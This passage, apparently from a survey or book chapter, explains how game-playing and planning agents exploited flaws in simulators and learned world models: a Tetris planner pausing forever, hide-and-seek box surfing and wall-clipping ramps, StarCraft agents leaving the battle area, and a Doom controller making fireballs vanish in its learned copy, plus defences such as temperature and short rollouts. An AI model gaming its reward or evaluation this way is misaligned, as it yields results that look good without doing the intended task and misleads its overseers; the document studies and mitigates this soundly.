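Five years earlier, a planner had found bugs in games for another console, the Nintendo Entertainment System. Murphy (2013) presented the working program at a humorous computer science conference in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*. Murphy recorded himself playing a game for a short time, and the program, which was not told the game's aim, looked through the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for combinations of values that tended to go up as he played, such as the score or Mario's position in the level. It then searched for button presses that made those values go up further.

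His earliest version tried all 256 combinations of the eight buttons for a single frame, a sixtieth of a second, and kept the best one. Mario at most twitched on the spot, because one frame of input rarely has a visible effect on the next frame.

The final version of the program kept 40 candidate sequences of button presses, each 50 to 800 frames long, so it looked 0.8 to 13 seconds ahead. In each round, it treated the first ten frames of each sequence as a possible next move. To test a move, it loaded a saved copy of the current state, played the move and then one of the 40 sequences, and scored the result, repeating this for every sequence. It then committed to the best move. It replaced the worst sequences with random ones or altered copies of the best. Choosing each ten-frame move, a sixth of a second, took up to 1,600 simulated runs, and the program needed about an hour to produce 16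 seconds of play.

Like the planner described by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, Murphy's planner carried out only the start of its plan before replanning. It had the advantage that the emulator always gives the same result for the same inputs, so it could save a good sequence and later play it out exactly as simulated.

The longest sequences had to cover the time between Mario's death and his reappearance. Dying changes the console's memory very little at first, so a planner that stopped sooner would not count the death as a loss. Murphy considered this requirement a flaw in his method because it depended on knowing something about the game.

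In one scene, Mario bounces off a Goomba, a small walking enemy, and rises towards the feet of another one above him. Touching an enemy from below normally kills him, but the game treats any contact as a stomp if Mario is moving downwards, even when the enemy is above him. His jump peaks just before the contact, so he is already falling when they touch, and the extra bounce from the stomp carries him to a platform he would otherwise have missed.

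This manoeuvre uses only ordinary button presses. The exploit depends on reaching the right height at the right moment, which the bounce off the lower Goomba sets up. The whole sequence fits easily within a lookahead of a few seconds, but a planner that looked only as far as the first bounce would have no reason to prefer that bounce to a safe jump.

Bugs in the game also worked against the planner. In the second level, early versions of the program made Mario jump onto a ledge with four coins, which led to a dead end, and stay there until time ran out. The bugs let the screen scroll slightly without Mario getting any further, and other values in memory, such as a frame counter and the position in the music, also kept rising, so the planner scored staying on the ledge as progress. The scoring was also at fault, and Mario got off the ledge after Murphy corrected an error in how the program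 weighted its combinations of values.

The same program also used the pause button in two games, and the emulator was not at fault in either. In Tetris it stacked blocks badly, paused just before losing and never resumed. In Bubble Bobble, a game about dinosaurs that trap monsters in bubbles, it paused for about a thousand frames when its position was bad, resumed when it had found a good sequence of inputs, and killed three monsters. The monsters stood still during the pause while the planner kept drawing new sequences, so pausing let it try more sequences at a hard moment.

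Murphy chose an emulator known for its accuracy, but his paper mentions two ways in which emulators differ from a real console. When a real console starts, its memory holds unpredictable values, whereas emulators usually fill it with a fixed pattern. Emulators also accept left and right pressed at once, which is almost impossible on the real controller. An exploit that relied on either difference might not work on a real console, even if the emulator reproduced the processor perfectly. Murphy's program mostly avoided such button combinations because it built its sequences from ten-frame pieces of his own play.

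### The key in Montezuma's Revenge

Blaming the emulator can also be a mistake. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a series of rooms, collects keys and avoids traps, random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, got round this by starting each training episode at a state taken from a recorded game. (Tim Salimans had also led the work on evolution strategies, but here the agent learned by a policy-gradient method.)

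At first, the agent started near the end of the recording. Once at least 20 per cent of its attempts matched the recorded score for the remaining part, the starting point moved a little further back, until the agent was playing the whole game. At each stage it had to learn only a short stretch, because it had already learned most of what came after.

Salimans and Chen measured the benefit on a toy problem, in which an agent walks along a cliff and must choose the right one of two actions at every step. A mistake sends it back to the start, and the only reward is at the end. With N steps, random search takes on the order of 2^N attempts, about a million for 20 steps. Starting the agent near the end and gradually moving the starting point back takes on the order of N², or 400. OpenAI's earlier announcement of the work, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), had said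 the time would grow only in proportion to N.

Salimans and Chen made the recording, which scored 71,500 points, with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. After about 50 billion frames of training on 128 graphics processors over two weeks, the agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes of play. It picked up more diamonds than the recording had and took a different route by using a key that had reappeared. This happens at 4 minutes 25 seconds in a double-speed video, nearly nine minutes into the game.

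The notes published with the code, OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), say that the agent learned to exploit a flaw in the emulator to make the key reappear in Montezuma's Revenge. If so, this was a simulator exploit that would not work on a console. But in their December 2018 paper, Salimans and Chen call the key's return a feature of the game that they had not known about, and explain that it came back because enough time had passed. If they are right, the agent used an ordinary rule of the game without exploiting a bug in either the game or the emulator.

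Both accounts come from the team that trained the agent. The paper's account is more credible because it is later and gives a specific cause. Neither mentions a test on a real console, which would settle the question.

The case still shows that a policy-gradient method can make use of events many minutes into a game, given enough help with exploration. According to the code notes, the discount factor was between 0.999 and 0.9999, which gives a planning horizon of 1,000 to 10,000 steps. If each step covers four frames, as is usual for Atari agents, the horizon is 1 to 11 minutes of play.

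The policy tolerated idle steps better than the one that found the Q*bert bug. Up to 30 idle steps at the start did little harm, and most episodes still matched or beat the score of the recording. Disturbances during play did more harm. The average score fell to 10,000 when the emulator repeated the previous action with a probability of 25 per cent at every frame, and to 8,400 when the agent took a random action 1 per cent of the time. Salimans and Chen observed that such disturbances also lowered human players' scores a lot, though by less.

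## Hide-and-seek: agents that moved while standing on boxes

Unlike a console game, which stays the same while an optimiser searches it for bugs, hide-and-seek has opponents that also learn, so a winning tactic may later fail. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics simulator. After about 380 million games, the seekers began to climb onto boxes and ride them to the hiders' shelters, using a force that did not push against the floor or any other surface.

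### The game and the training

A game lasts 240 time steps. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an arena with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls that change from game to game. For the first 96 steps the seekers cannot move and no agent gets any reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At every later step, each hider gets a reward of 1 if no seeker can see any hider, and -1 otherwise. Seekers get the opposite reward. Neither side gets a reward for touching objects.

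Each agent is a sphere with three kinds of action, which it can combine freely:

- *Move* applies a horizontal force to the agent or turns it.
- *Grab* binds the agent to the closest object for as long as the action stays on.
- *Lock* fixes an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it.

There is no action for jumping, so an agent leaves the floor by running up a ramp.

The agents trained by *self-play*, against opponents who were learning at the same pace. One policy network controlled both sides and was trained with a policy-gradient method. A second network, which saw the whole arena during training, estimated future return. The discount factor of 0.998 gave a planning horizon of about 500 steps, more than twice the length of a game.

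### Six strategies in order

Baker and colleagues give approximate game counts for the first five strategies. The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Strategy | Side | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building shelters from boxes and walls | Hiders | 25 million |
| Dragging a ramp to the shelter and going over the wall | Seekers | 100 million |
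| Moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them | Hiders | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking the spare boxes before building | Hiders | 458 million |

The counts are rough. In a separate test of training scale, agents trained with the standard settings took 132 million games, or 34 hours, to reach the ramp defence. The researchers had expected no new strategies after that, and Baker told Quanta that box surfing surprised them.

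The hiders learned to lock the boxes to stop surfing, but this only partly worked. Their average reward kept falling afterwards, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of preparation time before locking them all.

### Box surfing, action by action

In the example Baker and colleagues illustrate, a lone hider has locked both ramps and shut itself inside a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. The seeker cannot move the ramps, and the boxes are too high for it to climb from the floor, so it brings a box to a ramp.

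| What the seeker does | Where the same action is ordinary play |
|---|---|
| Grabs a loose square box | Hiders grab boxes to build shelters |
| Drags it next to a locked ramp | Seekers drag ramps to shelters |
| Lets go and runs up the ramp onto the box | Seekers run up ramps to get over walls |
| Grabs the box under it | The same grab as before |
| Applies the movement force towards the fort | Every agent moves this way |
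| Drops over the wall | Seekers enter shelters this way from a ramp |

A check on single actions would not flag any entry in the left-hand column. The new element is that the seeker uses grab and move while standing on the object it is holding.

The modelling choice behind the exploit is that the movement force acts on the agent whether or not it is touching the ground. A real walker moves forward by pushing the floor backwards. On the floor the simulator can leave out the backward push, because the floor would not have moved anyway. On top of a box the omission matters. A real rider's feet would push the box backwards exactly as hard as its grip pulled the box forwards, and the two would cancel. (Someone standing on a crate can shuffle it along in jerks, but only by using the crate's friction with the floor.) In the simulator there is no backward push, so rider and box accelerate together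 at

a = (F − f)/(m + M),

where F is the movement force, f the friction between box and floor, and m and M the masses of agent and box. Surfing works whenever F is greater than f.

Whether surfing counts as a simulator exploit depends on what the spherical agents represent. A drone could tow a box while sitting on it, because its propeller pushes against the air. An agent that walks or rolls could not do this in a perfect simulator. Baker and colleagues list surfing among the "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" that their agents exploited.

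As long as the hiders are out of sight, the seeker gets a reward of -1 at every step, whether it is fetching a box or standing still. The reward turns positive only when the seeker sees a hider, which may happen shortly before it reaches the fort because it can see over walls from the top of the box.

If the whole manoeuvre takes 90 steps, discounting reduces a reward at the end by only about 16 per cent. But the training method credits an action mostly with changes in the predicted return soon afterwards. The weight of each change falls by about 5 per cent per step of delay, so after 90 steps it is below 1 per cent of its initial value. The seeker therefore probably learned the manoeuvre from the end backwards, as the second network came to predict a good return first for riding a box and then for having a box beside a ramp.

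### Running away, vanishing ramps and launches

In early versions of the game, the arena had no edges. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, reports that the hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run away with it forever, so they always won. The researchers put walls around the arena and added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. A single penalty of 10 would hardly deter a hider that could earn 144 by staying hidden, so it presumably applies at every step outside.

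This escape obeys the laws of physics, since a person on an endless plain could do the same. The flaw was that the simulated plain had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a flaw in the environment rather than the reward, but note that the repair changed both.

Hiders also found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. This exploits a fault in how the simulator handles contact, and like surfing it requires first moving an ordinary object to a particular place. Seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to Packt Hub, a technology news site that reproduced OpenAI's list of exploits.

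The repairs that Baker and colleagues describe mostly left the physics unchanged. In a simpler version of the game, with one fixed room in a corner, both teams lose reward if they take an object outside the arena, which discourages agents from pushing a ramp through the wall but does not prevent it. The researchers kept box surfing in the game and presented it as the fifth stage of the agents' progress.

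A variant of the game suggests that a penalty may achieve little if it does not forbid the behaviour itself. Seekers had to collect food, and hiders had to protect it. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders used the preparation phase to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This exploited a gap in the rules, which stopped the seekers from moving but let other agents move them.

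To keep the hiders near the food, the game penalized them for going close to the outer walls after the preparation phase. With that penalty, the trap appeared after 70 billion samples of experience, compared with 35 billion without it. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the trap appeared after 140 billion samples, and the hiders avoided the walls by using a long box to push the seekers into the corner.

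### What competition adds

An opponent can change how much an exploit helps. Suppose the seekers have 144 steps in all, and a seeker needs 40 of them to get into a shelter with an available ramp or 90 by surfing on a box. Once inside, it sees the hiders until the game ends.

| Seeker's tactic | Score while ramps are free | Score once hiders lock the ramps |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp to the shelter | +64 | Not possible |
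| Box surfing | −36 | −36 |
| Neither | −144 | −144 |

Surfing is possible in both columns and scores the same in both, but it becomes the best tactic only when the hiders lock the ramps, which removes the easier one. Once the ramps are locked, a seeker facing a sealed shelter loses 1 per step anyway, so trying something new can't lower its score. By then the seekers had already learned to drag objects and climb ramps in earlier rounds, when both raised their score.

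The experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation, that the seekers had just trained for longer. They played about 270 million games between the ramp defence and the first surfing, more than twice as many as in all the training before the defence. One could test this by freezing the hiders' policy before they discover the ramp defence and training the seekers for another 300 million games. If surfing still appeared, the defence would not have been necessary. Baker and colleagues report no such test. Their main result comes from three training runs in one environment, and it shows when surfing appeared without varying the opponents.

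The researchers came closest to a controlled comparison when they varied how much the game changed between episodes. With random walls, all six strategies appeared, even when each side had a single agent and the boxes were always the same. Without walls, games with one to three agents per team reached only four strategies, and one-on-one games reached only two. The researchers kept the training batches the same size but do not report how long each variant trained, so some might have progressed further with more games.

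Still, the variants without walls are evidence that competition alone is not enough. In two of them, the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields instead of building shelters, so the seekers had no reason to learn to use ramps, and the contest stalled. Batch size also mattered, as runs with small training batches never reached the ramp defence. Neither did a run in which the second network saw only what the agent saw. That run got only as far as ramp use in the time available.

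Agents can also find exploits without a learning opponent. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Jakob Foerster of agents that trained on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents learned to walk out of the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's built-in program then took over and won the battles for them. Because their rewards were rising, the researchers had assumed that they were learning to fight. This shortcut was better than fighting from the beginning, whereas competition made the long and roundabout exploit in hide-and-seek worthwhile.

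### Later versions of the game

Later work on hide-and-seek has focused on reaching the early strategies faster. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) started many training games from intermediate positions, chosen by how fast the agents' estimates of their value were changing. For example, seekers often began next to a wall while learning to use ramps. Agents trained this way reached the ramp defence with half as many samples as ordinary self-play. The method resembles the one Salimans and Chen used for Montezuma's Revenge.

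Surfing did not appear there, because the game had one box, one ramp and a room with one door. Once the hiders have blocked the door with the box and secured the ramp, the seeker has nothing to ride. The paper treats this ramp defence as the best possible play for both sides. *SRL* (2023), a system for training on thousands of processors at once, also measured progress by the time needed to reach the ramp defence. Reaching it took almost twice as long on the same hardware in an arena of twice the size. Neither result gives an independent estimate of how long surfing takes to emerge.

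*AgentGarten* (2026) replaced the untrained networks with agents built on a pretrained model. One hider prepared the arena, and then one seeker took its turn. Both saw the scene only through images generated by a neural network, and they acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each side wrote notes on what had gone wrong, which it could read in the next round. Hiders built shelters by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers used ramps by round 10 (at most 50 games). According to the paper, these figures shouldn't be compared directly with the 25 million and 100 million games of 2019, because the pretrained agents already had general knowledge of objects and tools.

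The paper describes only intended behaviours, such as a seeker that fell short of the wall, moved the ramp closer and tried again. About 50 games are too few to show whether such agents would also find faults in the physics. Their prior knowledge might not help them much with box surfing, since what they know about real boxes would suggest it cannot work.

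## Doom: a policy trained inside a learned copy of the game

The seekers in hide-and-seek exploited a rule that people had written into the simulator. In the Doom experiment, a neural network learned the rules from recordings, so the player trained in a game that included the network's mistakes.

The scenario with the fireball-throwing monsters is called Take Cover. The player can step left, step right or stay put, and earns one point for each time step it survives. An episode ends when the player dies or after 2,100 steps, about a minute of play. A player solves the scenario by averaging more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive episodes.

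### Compressor, predictor and controller

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version of *World Models*, describes an agent built from three networks. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of a player moving at random and trained the first two networks on them.

The *compressor* turns each 64-by-64-pixel frame into 64 numbers. It learned by rebuilding frames from these numbers and reducing the difference from the originals. This training does not guarantee that the numbers hold what matters for survival. The compressor reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls in detail, but the finished copy of the game could not keep track of how many monsters there were.

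The *predictor* is a recurrent network, which carries a memory of 1,024 numbers, the *hidden state*, from one time step to the next. It uses the current compressed frame, the player's action and the hidden state to compute the probability that the player dies and a probability distribution over the next compressed frame. The distribution is a blend of five bell curves, so it can represent separate alternatives, such as a monster that either shoots or doesn't. To run the predictor as a game, a program draws the next frame at random from the distribution, feeds it back in as the current frame and repeats. It ends the episode when the predicted probability of death exceeds 50 per cent.

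The *controller* picks the action by multiplying each of the 64 frame numbers and 1,024 memory numbers by a weight and adding up the results. These 1,088 weights are its only parameters. An evolution strategy tuned them by comparing 64 variants at a time. Each variant's score was its average over 16 episodes played inside the predictor with different random draws. The controller played the real game only in the final test.

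### How the player put out fireballs

In the early runs where the controller stopped monsters from firing or put out their fireballs, it made only ordinary steps to the left or right. Only the sequence of steps mattered, because it put the predictor in a state where it assigned too low a probability to a fireball.

Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the ease of this exploit to the controller's access to the model's hidden state, or memory, which they compare to giving a player access to all the internal states of a game engine. In the real game, a monster's next shot depends on variables the player cannot see. In the copy, it depends on the compressed frame, the memory, the action and a random draw, and the controller receives the frame and the memory in full. The memory can show that a fireball is becoming likely before one appears on screen, and each action changes the memory. The search can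 therefore find weights that respond to these signs with whichever movement makes a fireball less likely.

The memory can also help a controller without giving it errors to exploit. In a car-racing game, a controller that received only the compressed frame averaged 632 points, and one that also received the memory averaged 906. That controller trained in the actual game, so it had no faulty copy to exploit, and the memory helped it anticipate the next bend. In Doom, the predictor also ran during the final test, but on real frames. The controller's movements still changed the memory, but this no longer affected the monsters.

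The recordings probably made matters worse. The 10,000 episodes contain roughly two million frames, but few come from late in an episode because a random player survives only 210 steps on average. A controller that survives 1,000 steps reaches stretches of play for which the predictor had hardly any examples.

The 50 per cent rule for deaths created another possible loophole. If the predictor put the chance of death at 40 per cent for ten steps in a row, the player would always survive under this rule, whereas with random draws it would survive all ten steps only 0.6 per cent of the time. Ha and Schmidhuber chose the rule because it was more stable than random draws, and they do not report that the controller exploited it.

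### The temperature setting

Their defence was to adjust how random the copy was, using a setting called the *temperature*, written τ, from Ha's earlier work on generating sketches. In that work, the temperature raises the weight of each bell curve in the predicted distribution to the power 1/τ, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and multiplies each curve's variance by τ. At τ = 1 the distribution is unchanged.

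Suppose the predictor gives a 90 per cent chance to nothing happening and a 10 per cent chance to a fireball. At a temperature τ of 1.15, the chance of a fireball rises to 13 per cent, and at 1.30 to 16 per cent. At 0.50 it falls to 1.2 per cent, and at 0.10 to about one in 3.5 billion.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game over 100 episodes. The table gives the controllers' scores and spreads in time steps survived, and adds the transfer gap.

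| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | not given | 210 ± 108 | |

The controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 beat the best earlier result on the public leaderboard, 820 ± 58, without having played the real game. Its transfer gap is negative because the copy was harder than the original at that temperature. In the copy, fireballs moved less predictably, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason.

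If the spreads are standard deviations over 100 episodes, each average is uncertain by about a tenth of its spread. The gap of −21 at temperature 1.30 would then be indistinguishable from zero, as would the difference between the real score at 0.10 and the random policy's score. It is therefore safer to call the controller trained at 0.10 "no better than random" than to say, as the paper does, that it was "underperforming even a random policy". The table gives one result per temperature, without repeated training runs, so chance variation in training could account for part of the difference between neighbouring rows.

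Scores inside the learned copy fall steadily as the temperature rises, so anyone who used them to choose a temperature would have picked 0.10, the worst setting in the real game. Although the controller learned entirely inside the copy, identifying 1.15 as the best temperature required testing in the real game at every setting.

### Monsters that never shoot

The first two rows have the largest gaps, but they are probably not cases of exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the predictor almost always produces its most likely next frame, which never contains a new fireball. The monsters therefore never shoot, and even a player that stood still would have survived to the time limit. This is *mode collapse*, in which the predictor stays in one part of its distribution and never reaches the part where fireballs form.

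A model score of 2,086 ± 140 fits this account. If 99 out of 100 episodes ran to the limit of 2,100 steps and one ended at step 700, they would have this average and spread. When nearly every variant gets the maximum score, the evolution strategy has no better variants to select, so the controller learns nothing. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls such a model *trivial*. The model cannot reverse the ranking of policies because it does not rank them.

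When the controller extinguished fireballs, by contrast, the copy did produce them, and the player survived because of how it moved, which is exploitation in the strict sense. Running a random policy in the model would be a simple way to tell the two failures apart. If the random policy also survives to the limit, the model has collapsed. If it dies early while the trained policy survives, the trained policy's survival depends on its actions, and a test in the real game shows whether those actions reflect skill or an exploit. The paper does not report the random policy's score in the model.

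Ha and Schmidhuber describe mode collapse only at a temperature of 0.10, but the scores at 0.50 are so similar that mode collapse probably explains them too. The result at 1.00 is better evidence of exploitation, because the predictor ran with its own estimates of uncertainty and the controller scored 277 steps (24 per cent) lower in the real game than in the learned copy. Some of that gap could come from ordinary prediction errors that the controller had not learned to exploit. The paper does not state the temperature of the early runs in which fireballs vanished, or how often this happened.

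### What randomness does to an exploit

Raising the temperature has at least two effects, and the results in the table don't distinguish between them. The predictor produces more fireballs, so the controller has to learn to dodge. Delicate exploits also become unreliable, because each random draw feeds back into the predictor's memory and the same movements no longer lead to the same place. If putting out a fireball requires 20 successive frames to go as expected, and each does so 95 per cent of the time, the exploit works in only 36 per cent of attempts. The evolution strategy averages over 16 episodes with different draws, which favours behaviour that works across many possible futures.

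This protection is incomplete because the controller receives the updated memory after every draw and can adjust its next step. Randomness also helps only against errors that depend on precise conditions. If the predictor consistently underestimated the probability of fireballs, the exploit would work in most sampled futures, and averaging over more of them would not reveal the mistake.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the errors in a learned reward average out to zero, a standard policy-gradient method still moves the policy in the right direction on average. The errors only make the estimate noisier, and more simulated episodes reduce that noise. But a vanishing fireball favours the player every time, so more episodes only strengthen the evidence that the trick works in the learned game.

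Randomness also makes the learned copy harder than it needs to be. At a temperature of 1.30, the controller averaged 753 steps in the real game, barely enough to solve the scenario and about 340 fewer than at 1.15. It played more safely, and its scores varied less, with a spread of 139 steps compared with 556 at 1.15. Ha and Schmidhuber warn that a copy with too much randomness is too difficult for the controller to learn anything from. Evolved robots also did better with a moderate amount of simulated noise than with none or a lot.

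### Dreamer: short rollouts from real states

Later systems rely less on randomness and more on limiting how far a policy can go inside the model. The best-known line of work is Dreamer, from Danijar Hafner and collaborators, which trains a policy on *imagined* episodes generated by a learned model. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe the third generation, DreamerV3, which handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. To their knowledge, it was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data or a hand-designed sequence of easier tasks.

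DreamerV3's imagined episodes last only 16 steps, whereas those in the Doom copy could last 2,100. Each DreamerV3 episode starts from a state that the agent recorded in the real environment, so the policy has at most 16 steps to cause errors in the model through a series of preparatory moves.

The optimiser still takes the distant future into account, because a discount factor of 0.997 gives a planning horizon of about 333 steps. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the return beyond the end of each imagined episode. If rewards arrive at a steady rate, the 16 imagined steps hold only about 5 per cent of the discounted total, and the rest comes from the critic's estimate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, points out that learning from imagined episodes spreads the model's errors through updates to both the policy and the value estimates. Short episodes alone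 therefore don't remove the problem, because a mistaken value can pass from one state to the next over many updates.

Two other features counteract this. The critic also trains on real recorded sequences, with 0.3 times the weight of the imagined ones. And the agent keeps playing in the real environment while it trains, so if it learns a trick that works only in the model, it will try the trick there, fail, and add the failure to the model's training data. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber had proposed this loop for harder tasks, though one round of data collection was enough for Take Cover.

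DreamerV3 also mixes 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into its predictions to prevent sudden jumps in the training loss. As a side effect, the model cannot become fully deterministic. The mixing might not have brought back the fireballs in the collapsed Doom copy, since many of the compressed numbers would probably have to change together for a fireball to appear.

DreamerV3's policy takes the model's hidden state as input, as the 2018 policy did, so any protection against exploiting the model's errors must come from the other measures. How much each contributes is unclear, because the ablation experiments test the training losses and reward scaling, not the short episodes or their real starting points. The article also does not compare imagined returns with real ones, so it reports no transfer gap.

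### Dreamer 4: no corrections from the real game

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play and did not let it interact with the game until the final test. If its policy had learned to exploit errors in the model, no new data would have corrected them. The setting is therefore closer to the Doom experiment than DreamerV3's was.

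Several features of the design limit the opportunities. Imagined episodes start from recorded scenes, the model stays frozen while the policy trains, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the recordings. Training also uses only the sign of each result, that is, whether an imagined return was above or below the critic's estimate. An absurdly high return from a fault in the model therefore pushes the policy no harder than a slightly good one. (The stated reason for this choice is to give equal attention to tasks with different scales of reward.)

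Half of the training sequences came from the recordings at random, and the other half showed players completing one of the tasks. As another precaution, the next-frame predictor learned only from the random half, to avoid what the paper calls "optimistic generations". A predictor trained mainly on successes would learn to predict that attempts to make a pickaxe usually succeed.

A person also played inside the models, completing 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's copy of Minecraft and 5 of 16 in Oasis, the best competing copy. In Oasis, large structures appeared after the player had placed only a few blocks, so a policy rewarded for building there could have collected its reward after a few moves. In Dreamer 4's copy, inventory items are sometimes unclear or change over time, and the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds.

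The table shows how often the agent obtained each item in the real game before and after training in imagination, across 1,000 one-hour episodes.

| Item | Before imagination | After imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The gains on iron tools are large and were measured in the real game, so what the policy learned in the model was mostly sound. The paper doesn't report the success rate inside the model or the length of the imagined episodes, so readers can't tell how much of the imagined success was false. The comparison in *Dream-MPC* shows that the gap between imagined and real results is easy to measure.

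### Correcting the model where the policy goes

DayDreamer, which *Physical AI* describes, applied the correction loop to physical robots by continuously updating the model with data from the latest policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, describes a similar system called World-VLA-Loop. It trains robot policies in a model that predicts video frames and whether the task succeeded. It then feeds the improved policy's own attempts back into the model, because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only a changed policy visits.

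Some recent systems also use longer imagined episodes than DreamerV3. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trains robot policies on imagined episodes of 50 steps, which worked better than episodes of 10 or 25. The policy is rewarded only for success at the end of a task, and longer episodes probably reach that point more often. The world model's training method is also meant to reduce how much errors accumulate over long predictions.

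A more direct approach trains the model against an opponent that looks for exploits. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) sets this up as a game in which one player adjusts the simulator and the other searches for the policy with the largest transfer gap. In the Doom copy, such an opponent would have had a reason to find the vanishing fireballs before the controller trained there. But measuring each policy's real value requires real experience, and a main reason to train in a learned model is to avoid needing that experience.

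## Planning over a learned model: a chemical reactor and a simulated cheetah

A planner can exploit a learned model without any training, because it searches the model anew each time it acts. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues observed this in two simulated systems, a chemical reactor and a two-legged runner called Half-cheetah (*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, 2019). They also found a task in which the planner did not exploit the model, and they proposed a defence that lowers the scores of plans that look unlike past experience.

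### Two ways to improve a plan

A plan is a list of actions for the next H steps, and its score is the sum of the rewards predicted for them:

G = r(o₁, a₁) + r(o₂, a₂) + … + r(o_H, a_H)

Here a₁ to a_H are the actions, and every observation after o₁ is a prediction. *Trajectory optimisation* is the search for the actions that maximise G. Boney and colleagues assume that the reward can be computed from the observations, so any false reward must come from a wrongly predicted observation.

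They compared the cross-entropy method with gradient ascent by Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. The program works backwards through the H predictions to find out how to change the actions, while the network's weights, which training would normally change, stay fixed.

People construct adversarial inputs the same way. For example, an attacker can keep an image classifier fixed and make small, calculated changes to an image's pixels until the classifier gives it the wrong label the attacker wants. Boney and colleagues call planning "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". They suspect this is why few people had used gradient methods for planning, even though these methods work so well for training.

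### A reactor above its pressure limit

The reactor is a single vessel in which substances A and C combine to form a liquid product, D. Three valves control two feeds and an outlet, and ten instruments report flows, pressure and composition. The task is to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour as fast as possible without exceeding the pressure at which the plant shuts down. (The paper's main text gives this limit as 300 kPa, but its appendix gives 3,000 kPa and a target pressure of 2,850, so the lower figure is evidently a slip.)

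Conventional controllers already do this job by adjusting the valves according to how far the measurements are from their targets. Boney and colleagues ran them with randomly chosen targets, recorded about half a million steps and trained a recurrent network to predict the next measurements. They then planned 300 steps (30 hours of operation) ahead and carried out the whole plan without replanning. The optimisation started from the controllers' valve settings, so the initial plan resembled the training data. It then used 10,000 rounds of Adam to bring the predicted production, pressure and composition closer to their targets.

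The resulting plan moved the valves abruptly. It scored well in the model, but in the simulated plant the measurements diverged from the predictions and the pressure exceeded the limit. The conventional controllers presumably move the valves more smoothly, so the recordings would have contained few abrupt movements for the model to learn from.

### Half-cheetah and Cartpole

Half-cheetah has six joints, and its reward is its forward speed. Boney and colleagues trained three models on it for 300 episodes each, using the PETS method with its usual cross-entropy planner. They then tested four planners on each model for five episodes. Two of the planners included the penalty for unfamiliar plans.

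| Planner | Average return |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 10,955 ± 2,865 |
| Cross-entropy method with penalty | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam | Failed |
| Adam with penalty | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

Without the penalty, Adam's actions drove the simulator into unstable states, so the paper gives no score for that case. The penalty's benefit to the cross-entropy method is less certain. If the spreads are standard deviations over 15 episodes, the difference of 2,012 is only about 1.8 times its standard error. The comparison may also favour the cross-entropy method, because the models were trained on data it had gathered, and so on behaviour like its own.

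Boney and colleagues took models trained for only five episodes, optimised a plan with either Adam or the cross-entropy method, and compared its predicted rewards with the rewards from carrying it out. In Cartpole, where a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, the predicted and actual rewards agreed for both optimisers. In Half-cheetah, the predicted rewards were far too high with Adam and less so with the cross-entropy method.

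The paper's explanation is the number of action dimensions, which is one in Cartpole and six in Half-cheetah. A simple argument from adversarial inputs suggests why this number should matter. Suppose a plan contains n numbers, and an error in the model raises the predicted return by g for each unit that any of them moves in its favourable direction. If every number moves by a small amount ε in a random direction, the rises and falls mostly cancel, and the predicted return typically changes by √n × εg. If gradient ascent moves every number by ε in its favourable direction, the predicted return rises by n × εg, which is √n times as much.

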